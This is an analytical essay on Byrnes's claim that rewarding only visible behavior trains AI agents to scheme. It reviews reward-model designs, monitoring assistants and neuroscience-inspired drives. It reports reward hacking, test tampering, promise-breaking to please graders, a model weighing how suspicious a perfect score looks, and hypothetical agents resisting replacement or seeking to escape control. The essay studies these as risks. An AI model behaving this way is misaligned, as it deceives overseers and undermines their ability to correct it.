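Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton about the kind of agent that will matter but disagrees about its reward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he imagines a fitness agent that attaches the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. If, in the toy version, this adds 20,000 steps a day without reducing sleep, the reward rises by 20a, which is a gain for any positive a. Setting a to zero would remove the gain, but then the agent would get no reward for real walks either. However often the user complains, no choice of a and b will reward walking without also rewarding the paint shaker.

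Byrnes makes the same argument about a reward with a hundred adjustable weights. If every setting leads a powerful agent to do something dangerous, a clever system for choosing among the settings doesn't help. He calls the range of settings a "100-dimensional snake pit". His other examples, such as forcing the user to exercise on pain of death or drugging them to make them sleep longer, are worse than the paint shaker.

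Byrnes admits that he may have misread the proposal, which is brief. The network that Silver and Sutton describe takes in the agent's interactions with the user as well as sensor readings, so it improves on the toy version: it could learn that steps don't count when the user says the tracker is on a paint shaker. But the reward then depends on what the user says, and Byrnes argues that a capable agent could increase its reward by pressuring the user or otherwise influencing the feedback. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) raises a related problem, that an agent may manipulate a reward function that is still being learned while it acts.

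Leike and colleagues had suggested a partial remedy in which the agent's *current* reward model scores its plans. Suppose the agent considers bullying the user into giving better ratings. Its future ratings would be excellent, but the current reward model scores the bullying itself and, if it has learned well, gives it a low score. An agent that plans this way has no incentive to tamper with its reward.

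The remedy creates a problem for a lifelong agent, though, because the agent would also judge corrections by its current standards. While b is still 1, the assistant's reward model gives each late walk +2. A complaint would raise b and end the walks, so preventing the complaint would be worthwhile by the current standard. Silver and Sutton need an agent that lets the user correct its reward function, and protecting the current reward from tampering doesn't by itself provide that.

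Sutton replied to Byrnes on X. The original paper already partly answers Byrnes: an agent that learns from experience could notice when it is causing distress and change its behavior. In podcast remarks that Byrnes quotes, David Silver said that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would change course as soon as its paperclips began to upset people. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

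For a fitness app, Silver and Sutton's optimism seems reasonable. Someone would soon notice the paint shaker, and the agent couldn't stop them from fixing the problem. Byrnes, however, is talking about an agent that foresees the correction and can prevent it. He also doesn't prove his claim that every setting would be dangerous, but challenges others to propose a specific reward function and promises to show how an agent could game it.

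He thinks a good reward function probably exists. Leike and colleagues argue for the same conclusion. If acceptable behavior is possible at all, a reward function that gives reward only when the agent's whole history is acceptable would make acceptable behavior optimal. But a reward model has to learn to recognize such histories from what people can see and judge, and the argument doesn't show that it can.

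### Are human values easy to learn?

AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that an AI's good behavior is likely to carry over to new situations better than its abilities do. Many people who worry about powerful AI expect the opposite. In a paper on training language models, Millidge was struck by the conjecture that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy it trains.

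Part of Millidge's evidence comes from language models. Their reward models are often tiny additions to a large network, sometimes a single layer, and they work well without much effort. Language models can also judge whether an action is ethical, and their judgments are "not obviously worse" than those of humans. Millidge thinks this is unsurprising, because people constantly discuss their values and a network that learns to predict their writing also learns those values with almost no extra effort.

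A tiny reward model works because the large network beneath it has already learned to understand the text. A brain-like agent that learns from scratch starts without such a network, but its engineers could still build the reward model from a language model, much as recent robot reward models start from networks trained on images and text. Millidge's evidence therefore applies fairly well to the reward model, even if the agent isn't a language model. It is much less informative about what the agent would come to value after years of training on the reward model's scores.

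His other arguments are more general. He repeats the point that checking is easier than producing, and adds that a reward model can be cautious by treating anything unfamiliar as bad. He also argues from human experience that people usually get into trouble because they don't know what they want or can't bring it about, and rarely because they mistake a bad situation for a good one. Young children know very well when things aren't going their way, long before they can do much about it.

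The example of children is weaker than it looks, because a child who is furious about a broken toy is judging by its own wants, which on Byrnes's account develop from innate drives. The example suggests that a creature can judge early in life if it already has a reward function. But a reward model has to learn what *somebody else* wants, which is closer to the first assumption of Leike and colleagues.

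Byrnes also separates understanding what people want from caring about it. He gives the example of a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social drives would learn that Ahmed wants ice cream and that queuing is a way to get it, but wouldn't care whether Ahmed gets any. Hunters and soldiers likewise use their understanding of other minds against the animals or people they mean to kill. So a brain-like AGI could learn everything about human values from the internet and remain indifferent to them.

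A reward model partly closes this gap by turning knowledge of human values into a reward, but the agent's value function still has to learn from that reward. Millidge considers it trivial to make an agent plan toward a given value function, but he doesn't fully understand how to instill values in an agent that combines planning with habits learned directly from reward. An actor-critic agent with a world model is roughly this kind of agent. He also accepts that a policy could find errors in a reward model if it optimized directly against it without restraint, especially if the policy were much larger than the reward model.

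### A judge that keeps up with the agent

Readers of Byrnes's posts have applied Millidge's argument to brain-like AGI. One commenter suggested training its reward function on a large set of synthetic examples in which an AI behaves well even when people behave badly. Engineers would do this early, before the agent could deceive anyone. The commenter argued that with enough control over the data, the choice of learning algorithm would matter much less. Byrnes replied that the reward would still depend only on what the agent does. If the reward function rewarded an agent for confessing to bad intentions, the agent would learn to confess whether or not it had any. He added that Millidge is mostly discussing a different problem, which is whether good judgment carries over to new situations, while Byrnes thinks that nobody can yet prevent scheming even in familiar ones.

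Another commenter pointed out that the reward model can be as capable as the agent it judges. Companies already build reward models and policies for language models from the same kind of network. The commenter also mentioned spam filters, which are hard to fool. But they conceded that DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models when training its reasoning model R1-Zero, because such models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning.

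Byrnes doubts that an equally capable judge is available for a brain-like agent. The agent's ability would come from planning, brainstorming and continuous learning, and a judge that could match it would need to do the same things in pursuit of a good end. That judge would already be an aligned AGI, which is what the engineers were trying to build.

This objection is strong if judging a plan takes as much ability as making it, which Leike and colleagues deny. If several weaker assistants can each check one part of a plan, none of them has to be an AGI. The objection is stronger when the agent is hiding something, since the checkers then have to work out what to look for. A judge might also understand plans very well without having long-term aims. Byrnes's argument makes that seem difficult but doesn't rule it out.

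Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 Atari paper, has long favored judges that improve along with the agent. In a 2022 remark that Byrnes quotes in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he said he was most optimistic about training on "a reward function that gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained". In another discussion, he described a planning AI and a supervising AI that learn from the same data, and asked why the planner's skill should extend to new and dangerous plans but the supervisor's ability to assess them should not.

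Byrnes isn't sure what Christiano has in mind, but guesses that AI assistants would help people catch bad behavior. He first replied that the assistants would be imperfect and would also be misaligned. A commenter he credits as Rohin objected to both points. Rohin argued that the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. He also argued that a trustworthy person can oversee the first assistant, which then helps oversee the next.

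Byrnes accepted part of this and rewrote the passage. He now grants that assistants might stop a comparably powerful agent from progressing very far from small deceptions to serious ones. He still expects the agent to want to escape control if it could be sure of getting away with it, because imperfect assistants would teach it to avoid getting caught. He compares it to a small child who enjoys climbing trees and says he would like to go to space. Stopping the child from wanting to go would be very hard, even though keeping him out of a rocket is easy.

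The assistants supervising the household robot would therefore always need to be nearly as capable as the robot. They might keep its behavior good for thirty years without making it trustworthy, and an update that improved the robot's planning but not the assistants could give it its first real chance to deceive them.

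## The case that rewarding visible behavior trains an agent to avoid being caught

Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn deception from the reward itself, even if its engineers never intend it. A reward model trained on clips can score only what the clips show, so it gives the same score to a robot that never steals and to one that steals without anyone noticing. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he argues that an agent trained this way will learn to dislike getting caught rather than to dislike stealing. His argument has five steps:

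1. The reward depends only on the agent's visible behavior and the state of the world.
2. The people and programs that judge this behavior miss some misconduct.
3. Misconduct that they miss therefore earns as much reward as good conduct, and sometimes more.
4. Over time, the agent's value function comes to rate getting caught as bad and unnoticed misconduct as good.
5. An agent that plans well extends this lesson to new situations, including some where the stakes are much higher.

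All the reward models described so far reward only visible behavior. This is a design choice, and Byrnes hopes to avoid it with a reward that also responds to the agent's thoughts. Hardly anyone disputes the empirical claim that judges miss some misconduct. Even the Atari contractors, who could see the whole screen, often gave less useful labels than a program that knew the true reward.

A reward model can't lower the score for something it doesn't detect, so undetected misconduct earns at least as much as good conduct that looks the same. Whether it earns more depends on the task, and an agent has no reason to prefer hidden misconduct unless it saves effort or produces a better-looking result. Most of the disagreement is about what the agent learns from such rewards and how broadly it generalizes, which are also empirical questions.

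Suppose the household robot gets a reward of 1 for a floor that looks clean. Sweeping properly is slow, so discounting reduces its value to 0.8. Pushing the crumbs behind the fridge is quick and gets the full 1, unless the judge notices, which happens one time in ten and gives a reward of −5. A robot that can't predict when the judge will notice gets an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 from hiding crumbs. That is less than 0.8, so it learns to sweep properly.

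Now suppose the robot's world model improves until it can predict when the judge will look behind the fridge. Its value function can then learn separate estimates, 1 for hiding crumbs when nobody will look and −5 for hiding them when somebody will. The engineers haven't changed the penalty, but the robot starts to hide crumbs when it predicts that nobody will look. It had avoided hiding them before only because it couldn't predict when the judge would check.

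Hiding crumbs is much less ambitious than *scheming*, by which Byrnes means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do something extremely harmful. He expects agents to scheme because money, computing power and influence would help them score higher on almost anything. For example, an agent rewarded for scientific papers could use them to run more experiments. He admits that this part of the argument isn't conclusive, since learning algorithms often miss strategies that would earn more reward. He counts an agent as a schemer even if its chance never comes, so his claim is about what the agent wants, not what it will manage to do.

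### Why more labels may not help

Byrnes argues that collecting more comparisons, including many in which people mark sly behavior as bad, would not solve the problem, because an agent able to fool a human observer could also fool a network trained on that observer's judgments. The network is probably easier to fool, because trained networks can give strange scores to unfamiliar inputs and reinforcement learning tends to find those inputs. More labels would help catch some of the misconduct that got through before, but on Byrnes's account the agent would learn what still gets through.

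Engineers could also penalize anything unfamiliar, as Millidge suggests. Byrnes thinks this would stop the agent from developing new ideas. To avoid that, a commenter on his post proposed that the reward model estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its score. If an unusual plan has an estimated reward of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, its adjusted score is −5 and the agent doesn't try it. If a small, safe trial reduces the standard deviation to 1, the score rises to 5 and the plan becomes worth trying.

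The agent could then still have new ideas but would have to investigate them cautiously. This addresses the worry about novelty well, but it helps less with misconduct that looks ordinary, because nothing about a floor that looks clean would make a reward model uncertain.

Asking the agent about its intentions has the same problem, because the reward model receives only the answer and can't compare it with the intention. Engineers can check some reports against the facts, for instance by looking behind the fridge after the robot says it swept there. This gives the robot a reason to be accurate about things that somebody might check, but by Byrnes's argument, it may learn to be accurate only about those things.

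### Can punishment teach honesty?

Byrnes expects an agent that loses reward whenever someone catches it misbehaving to learn the rule "behave well unless you can get away with it", if it lacks people's innate drive to fit in and follow norms. That rule is consistent with the agent's rewards, but "behave well" is not, because some bad behavior is rewarded. Most children whose parents punish them for lying grow up to be fairly honest, but Byrnes thinks their innate drive makes them a misleading guide to whether such an agent would come to dislike dishonesty in general.

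Engineers could plant false opportunities to misbehave, known as honeypots, and punish the agent for taking them. Byrnes recommends honeypots as a check, but he doesn't expect them to change what the agent wants. He imagines a prisoner who has been harshly punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner won't wait for the police. He still wants to escape, and the punishments have taught him which attempts fail.

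But the prisoner wanted freedom before anybody punished him, while the robot's values are still forming when the engineers start to punish it. If they caught nearly all its misconduct in its early years, it might never learn that undetected misconduct can be rewarding. It might even avoid finding out, as people avoid addictive drugs. Byrnes doubts that anyone could catch enough. An agent has to break rules sometimes to learn them, and the small cases are the hardest to judge. For example, it can be hard to tell flattery from manipulation, or leaving out a barely relevant detail from hiding misconduct.

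Byrnes argues that learning algorithms readily pick up exceptions that affect reward, so an agent can learn "follow the rules except when nobody will notice" even though "follow the rules" is simpler. MuZero, for example, can learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. This is his answer to people who hope that simplicity will favor honesty. Simplicity might determine which of two rules an agent learns if both had earned the same reward, but in his argument the agent has already earned more reward by using the exception.

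An experiment with a language model supports him. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests written as math problems and penalized it for answering harmful requests written plainly. Within 60 training steps, the share of new math-form requests that it answered harmfully rose from 8 to 82 percent, while the share for plain requests barely rose. The model had learned a rule with an exception, but the experimenters rewarded the exception on purpose and gave it an obvious cue. The cue that nobody is watching would usually be subtler, and an agent would have to discover it for itself.

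### Comments from other researchers

Rohin, whose objections about AI assistants led Byrnes to rewrite part of his post, also questioned whether secret power-seeking would benefit an agent soon enough to motivate it. He argued that any reward covers behavior over some limited period, T, and that an agent has little reason to seek power if the benefits arrive after T, which is currently short. Byrnes replied that people don't seem to have such a limit, since his ten-year-old son has a thirty-year career plan. Another commenter expected T to grow, perhaps to ten years or more, because the most valuable tasks need long memories.

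Rohin's point is strong for a model that is trained on hour-long tasks and rewarded for each one separately. It is weaker for the household robot, whose value function connects what it does today with later rewards and whose working life is one continuous episode. DeepMind's proposal to have people approve each step would deliberately keep T short.

Byrnes also worried that training for short-term aims might accidentally produce long-term ones. Rohin thought this justified saying that scheming "might happen", but not that the approach was "doomed". Byrnes agreed and moved the point to a footnote. He also played down the passage about small deceptions shading into large ones, and acknowledged that it wasn't decisive. After a comment from Jeremy Gillen, he corrected a sentence implying that an AI unable to learn complicated preferences couldn't be dangerous. He added the prisoner later, in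 December 2025.

None of this changed Byrnes's main conclusion that almost every reward function in the literature will eventually lead to scheming. One commenter asked whether the argument also applies to rewards that respond to the agent's thoughts, since the agent could learn to fake its thoughts if the reward responded to them imperfectly. Byrnes partly agreed and wrote that he still had to work out whether, and how, the argument fails for such rewards.

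### What language models show

Companies already train language models on human preferences, and most of these models don't appear to want to escape or seize power. Since preference training adds little to what these models can do, Byrnes doesn't expect it to produce a skilled schemer. Preference training also usually scores one answer at a time, which gives a model little reason to make long plans. But models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers have lied and cheated, and he expects more of this training to dilute the good habits they pick up from human text.

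Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations, and then rewarded it for breaking those rules. The constitution training slowed the change in behavior but didn't prevent it. After 60 steps of these rewards, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 percent of requests written in mathematical form, compared with 82 percent for the original model given the same rewards. By 120 steps the difference had nearly disappeared. The constitution-trained models also learned to cheat on coding tasks, even when the experimenters kept rewarding them for following the constitution.

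The earlier training did affect how the models misbehaved. The constitution-trained models gave 92 percent of their harmful answers after reasoning that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so for 34 percent. Automated monitors also caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' cheating. But these models still cheated less than the original on short writing tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks they had trained on.

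These results fit Byrnes's view that reward can overcome good habits when the two conflict. They also fit a milder view, that the damage is limited to behavior fairly similar to what was rewarded. Since the experimenters rewarded the misconduct deliberately and often, the results don't show how much harm an occasional undetected case would do.

### When reward-seeking might emerge

The robot could hide crumbs out of habit, without knowing that a judge exists. An agent that thinks about its judge can apply what it learns much more widely. Researchers call an agent *reward-seeking* if it forms beliefs about what its grader, the program or person that scores it, will reward, and acts on those beliefs.

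*Physics of RL* (2026) sets out a toy model of when training would favor reward-seeking. On each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about the reward or relies on skills that belong to the task. Let p be the share of attempts in which it reasons about the reward. The model resembles the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b)

where a is the average reward with such reasoning and b is the average reward without it. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, p grows, slowly at first and then faster. If the agent's ordinary skills improve until b equals a, the growth stops.

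Training on many tasks favors a habit that helps with all of them. Skill at washing dishes is little use for ironing, but asking what the judge wants to see may help with both. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training includes enough different tasks. The number of tasks needed follows roughly a power law in how rare reward-seeking was at the start.

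This would be a problem for a lifelong agent, since thirty years in a home would provide very varied training. But the result assumes that reward-seeking raises rewards on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post also calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that an agent that practices a task without thinking about the reward gets no better at doing it while thinking about the reward. A commenter added that the model should include how hard each approach is to learn. Nobody has yet confirmed the equations on real training runs, so they are best treated as a hypothesis about what to measure.

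### Measuring reward-seeking in current models

It is hard to tell from behavior alone whether a model cares about what its developers want or what its grader rewards, because the two usually match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) separated the two motives by changing what models believed. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions saved at different stages of training. They trained one copy of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and company leaders who want honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

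Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish a coding task. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A late checkpoint broke it 87 and 9 percent of the time, respectively. The gap between the two rates grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

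The team also tested trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more when it disagreed with users or company leaders. When users and company leaders disagreed with each other, the results changed comparatively little. The models had become more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to everything they read.

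Another result suggests that rewarded misconduct can spread to new situations. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had rewarded two models for passing coding tests without checking how they passed, and both learned to tamper with the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on a style question. The average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The invented documents contained nothing about test tampering, so the models had apparently learned something more general about satisfying graders.

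Anthropic found related signs in Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, the model's internal activity suggested awareness of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also reported that a Claude Mythos model, after gaining unauthorized access to the correct answers, reasoned about how suspicious a perfect score would look. This case is the closest to what Byrnes predicts, because the model's reasoning concerned the risk of being caught.

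The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short tasks. The team also had to adjust the method extensively before it gave reliable results. A language model can learn about graders from text, while a brain-like agent might have to discover its reward model through experience, though thirty years is probably long enough to do so. Most importantly, a reward-seeker isn't necessarily a schemer. The late checkpoint kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The measurements support the claim that reward can teach an agent to follow its judge instead of its developers, but they are much weaker evidence that it would make secret long-term plans.

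### The usual agent debugging loop

Developers who find such behavior will try to train it away by the same trial and error they use on other loopholes. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop. He says the loop has made impressive reinforcement learning possible even though nobody has a general solution to specification gaming or goal misgeneralization.

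Byrnes expects the loop to fail once an agent can plan around it, much as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. The loop's success with today's simpler agents doesn't help settle whether he is right, because we would expect that success whether the loop will always work or will work only until agents can foresee it.

Evidence could come from agents that try to hide misconduct before they are good at it. Byrnes worries that developers would treat these warning signs as ordinary bugs, train them away and congratulate themselves. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes how training them away could replace a visible problem with a hidden one. An agent that cares only about its current reward is probably noticeable at first. If developers honestly offered it control of its own training in a sealed-off system, it would tend to give itself the maximum reward,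 even knowing they would then try to change it.

If developers keep training against that result, they may end up with an agent that cares about remaining in use, which Redwood Research calls an influence-seeker. Such an agent would behave well in the test because misbehaving could get it replaced. Redwood considers it far from certain that any of these motives will develop. The danger also depends on how much of its work the agent treats as one task with a shared reward. Seizing power is unlikely to increase its reward within a short task, but it might if the agent treats its whole working life as one task, as a lifelong learner could.

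Byrnes himself expected the loop to handle obvious misconduct for some time. When a commenter raised o3's dishonesty in 2025, he called it a minor problem that companies would soon correct without new ideas. That now looks too optimistic. Højmark and colleagues report that in June 2026 the evaluation organization METR detected cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The loop has trouble even with misconduct that people can see, although the cheating is still visible enough to count.

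Developers can still detect some misbehavior by keeping certain tests out of training. Redwood warns that this isn't enough, because other changes to training can also teach an agent to avoid detection. If the tests keep finding misaligned agents, developers must choose between using an agent they know is misaligned, training against the warning signs, and falling behind their competitors.

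## The case for built-in drives modeled on the brain

Most people who are alone in a friend's house don't steal anything, even if they are sure nobody would find out. Byrnes's argument about getting caught implies that people who had learned their values from rewards for visible behavior would steal whenever it was safe. He thinks most people behave differently because the human reward function also responds to thoughts. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he describes human social instincts as an apparent existence proof that some reward functions don't produce ruthless agents, which is why he wants to model an AGI's reward on those instincts.

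### Crude detectors and learned predictors

Byrnes compares the Steering Subsystem to the part of a tax program that handles special cases, such as the extra forms a company must attach in California. The subsystem is a large collection of separate rules that help an animal survive. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. Another responds to undernourishment by causing hunger, making food rewarding, and reducing fertility and pain sensitivity.

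Many of these rules depend on detecting something in the outside world. Mice run from a dark shape that expands in the upper part of their field of view, because it is often a bird diving at them. This reaction starts in the superior colliculus, a small visual area in the brainstem. *Two subsystems* explains that it can't start in the visual cortex, which on Byrnes's account learns from scratch. A mouse's cortex may develop a pattern of activity for birds, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will carry it. The detectors in the superior colliculus are crude. *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* cites evidence that the human face detector responds to any three dark blobs in a rough triangle.

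It is hard to see how such crude detectors could produce human motives. Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire and feels ashamed. The bad feeling comes largely from the Steering Subsystem, but the concepts of scientists and admiration exist only in the learned world model.

Byrnes proposes that the brain contains hundreds or thousands of small learned predictors, which he calls *thought assessors*. Each one takes in activity from the world model and predicts a single signal from the Steering Subsystem a fraction of a second before it arrives. One might predict goosebumps, another crying and another a sweet taste. Each predictor learns from the difference between its prediction and the actual signal. After a child has eaten cake a few times, the sweetness predictor will respond to the mere thought of cake.

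A predictor with extra circuitry that forms a loop can anticipate events further ahead, such as a meal in the next ten minutes. *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* connects this arrangement to temporal difference learning. One of the predictors estimates how good or bad a thought is overall, so it acts as the brain's value function.

The Steering Subsystem also receives the other predictors' outputs and can react to a prediction as though the event had already happened, so the predictors can change the reward itself. This makes the brain's reward function partly learned, like a reward model, but a thought assessor learns from the animal's own pain, hunger, fear and other innate reactions rather than from people's answers about clips.

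### The spider under the bed

Byrnes uses a spider to show what the learned part adds, most fully in *Social drives 1* (2025). Suppose seeing a spider gives a reward of −1 because an innate detector responds to it. The person then hears that the spider has crawled under the bed. It is still a threat, but no innate detector can respond to a spider that is out of sight.

At first, the value function might assign the hidden spider a value of −0.8, because thinking about it resembles seeing it. But the reward that follows is zero. Under the temporal difference rule, with a learning rate of 0.5 and no later rewards, the estimate shrinks to −0.4, then −0.2, then −0.1. The person would soon stop minding hidden spiders, and could avoid the negative reward from a visible one by closing their eyes.

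Now suppose a thought assessor contributes to the reward. It has learned from visible spiders, and the thought of a hidden one is similar enough that it outputs −0.8. The Steering Subsystem turns this output into an actual reward of −0.8. The value function's estimate matches that reward, so the estimate doesn't shrink, and the person keeps avoiding the bed.

Byrnes's term for this is generalization upstream of the reward signal. A reward model also does some of this generalizing, since it scores clips that nobody has labeled. But it can generalize only from one clip to another, whereas Byrnes's predictors generalize from a sight to a thought.

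If the predictor kept learning while the spider was under the bed, it would have no innate reaction to predict, and its output would shrink toward zero. Byrnes proposes that the predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to what they see, though it keeps producing outputs the rest of the time. He adds that a spider in view forces the person to pay attention to it, so someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared will learn to fear spiders and cobwebs but not Taylor Swift.

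### Sympathy and approval

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes builds a theory of compassion from the same parts. Innate detectors for faces, voices and touch switch on a signal that means roughly "thinking of a person". A predictor learns to switch on the same signal when one only thinks of a person. The signal briefly turns attention away from one's own bodily feelings, so the predictors that normally respond to those feelings respond instead to whatever the cortex associates with the other person. If that person looks stressed, the stress predictor responds, and the Steering Subsystem treats its output as that person's stress.

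The resulting reward depends on whether Zoe registers as a friend or an enemy, and on how much seems to be at stake. As a toy formula,

reward = f × a × p

where p is how pleased Zoe seems (negative if she is distressed), a is how important the encounter feels, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If p is −0.8, a is 0.5 and f is 1, her distress produces a reward of −0.4. If f is −1, the same distress produces +0.4. Byrnes calls the friendly version *sympathy reward* and the hostile one *schadenfreude reward*.

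*Approval reward* comes from the same circuit. The detectors respond strongly when somebody makes eye contact or says "hey", and the other person is usually thinking about you then, so you learn to want people to feel good about you in particular. Imagining someone's reaction also produces a little reward. For example, someone whose friends like baggy jeans can feel proud of wearing them by picturing what the friends would think. Byrnes guesses that a person might imagine such reactions 10,000 times a day.

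A household robot with approval reward could get a negative reward just for thinking about hiding crumbs behind the fridge, even if the resident would never look there, because it would picture her disappointment.

In a thought experiment by Byrnes, an all-powerful being offers him some benefit every day in return for harming aliens so far away that nobody will ever know. By the tenth day, he can have a bubble tea for his spouse if he lets the being destroy a planet of billions. He would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering would feel bad. An AGI with a behaviorist reward would lose no reward by accepting, and he expects it to learn to take such offers.

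The aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they would trigger none of his innate detectors. Byrnes proposes that the brain updates its learned detector of people only when people are physically present. Getting away with things in private therefore never teaches it that absent people don't count. He admits that this is oversimplified, and the explanation works only if the brain pauses the right part of its learning at the right times.

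### The evidence from neuroscience

Dopamine is the best-supported link between the brain and reinforcement learning. The activity of some dopamine neurons closely resembles a *reward-prediction error*, which measures how much better or worse events turn out than expected. The temporal difference rule uses the same quantity to correct its estimates. This finding supports the idea that the brain learns from something like reward, but it doesn't show what the reward function contains.

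Research on songbirds fits Byrnes's theory more closely. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song and practices it thousands of times. As Asterisk describes, its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note is closer to the memorized song or further from it, and this error signal is suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. The reward signal therefore depends on what the bird has learned and on its social situation, as Byrnes's theory requires, but the finding doesn't show that a thought assessor makes the comparison. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the learning center, and this fits the idea of many separate predictors.

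Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, reviewed recent atlases of the whole mouse brain, which classify neurons by the genes they express. The atlases show the greatest diversity of cell types in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions, though many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially diverse. The cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons, but these are mostly copies of the same types. Chen and Macosko argue that a learning system can grow by copying one unit many times, while every innate rule needs its own circuit. They describe the deep regions as a biological reward function.

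The cell counts come from several atlases and seem reliable, at least for mice, but rewards are only one possible reason for the diversity. Swallowing, for example, requires the brainstem to control dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinate them with breathing. Hundreds of such routines would need specialized cells even if none involved reward. The interpretation also isn't independent support for Byrnes, since Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring it and for helping with the writing.

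Stimulation experiments are more direct evidence that these regions produce motives. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of cells can cause thirst, itching or nausea. In a few human patients, stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases show that the deep regions can set off complex emotions, but not how a thought would normally trigger them.

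There is less evidence for a compassion circuit. A Harvard laboratory identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and company more attractive afterward. Rats will free other rats from restraints, but only those they feel friendly toward. Byrnes considers the rat study compatible with his circuit but concedes that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

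Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and short-term predictors, and fairly confident about the role of attention. He calls the social circuits speculative and hasn't located the neurons that would distinguish friends from enemies. Even Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Dopamine prediction errors, crude innate detectors and the distribution of cell types are experimental findings, but the idea that learned predictors turn thoughts about other people into rewards is Byrnes's synthesis.

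### How innate drives compare with a trained reward model

| | Reward model trained on comparisons | Innate drives, on Byrnes's account |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the training signal | People's choices between clips | Innate reactions such as pain and hunger, which also train the predictors |
| What the reward can respond to | Whatever the clip shows | The body, the senses and thoughts |
| Fixed or revised | Engineers can retrain it at any time | The rules are fixed, but their strengths change with age and circumstances, and the predictors keep learning |
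| New situations | It generalizes from labeled clips, and people can label its mistakes | The predictors generalize, but the innate rules may no longer suit the environment |
| Who can tamper with it | Engineers, raters and anyone who can mislead them, including the agent | The individual, through drugs or by looking away, and other people, by faking emotions |

Innate drives can respond to more than a reward model can, but they are much harder to correct. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate at the same time of year. Similarly, people still crave sugar even though it is now plentiful. If a reward model developed a fault like this, engineers could collect new labels and retrain it.

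An AGI's drives wouldn't have to be as rigid as a person's, since its engineers could edit them. But other people, or the AGI itself, might be able to edit them too. Human drives are protected by being deep in the brainstem, so people can interfere with their own only indirectly, as an alcoholic does by taking disulfiram. An AGI's reward function would be a file on a computer, so copying human drives wouldn't copy that protection.

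Engineers could also build these drives from better parts than evolution did. Byrnes notes that a classifier for human speech is trivial to build with today's tools, and a robot could recognize people by more than a pattern of three dark blobs. But the same tools could also improve a trained reward model. Chen and Macosko suggest that AI systems may be hard to align because their reward functions lack the many opposing drives of an animal. But a reward model can also have many parts, and annotators have already taught one robot's reward model to judge speed, hygiene and care separately.

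### Can anyone write the drives as code?

Nobody can yet fully specify the human brain's built-in drives. Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and neuroscience, agree that a full description of the human reward function might take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Byrnes's theory covers only a few of the social drives, and only in outline. He says in *Two subsystems* that nobody knows how to write any drive, human or invented, that would definitely keep an AGI under control. That includes the apparently simple drive to do whatever a supervisor wants.

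Even with the right circuits, engineers would have to decide how strong to make each drive. Byrnes thinks people at either extreme of almost any drive end up with serious psychological problems, and he wouldn't know how to find a healthy level between them without experiments. The experiments could also be misleading, since an AGI might pass its tests and then turn out to feel compassion for other AIs but not for humans.

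Developers may also have little reason to build in compassion. An AGI probably needs some curiosity to start learning, but Byrnes sees no reason why it would need compassion. A reward for increasing a company's bank balance would be much easier to write and would work well for a while. He expects developers to choose rewards like this and to start thinking about compassion only after their AGIs are running.

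### When compassion fails

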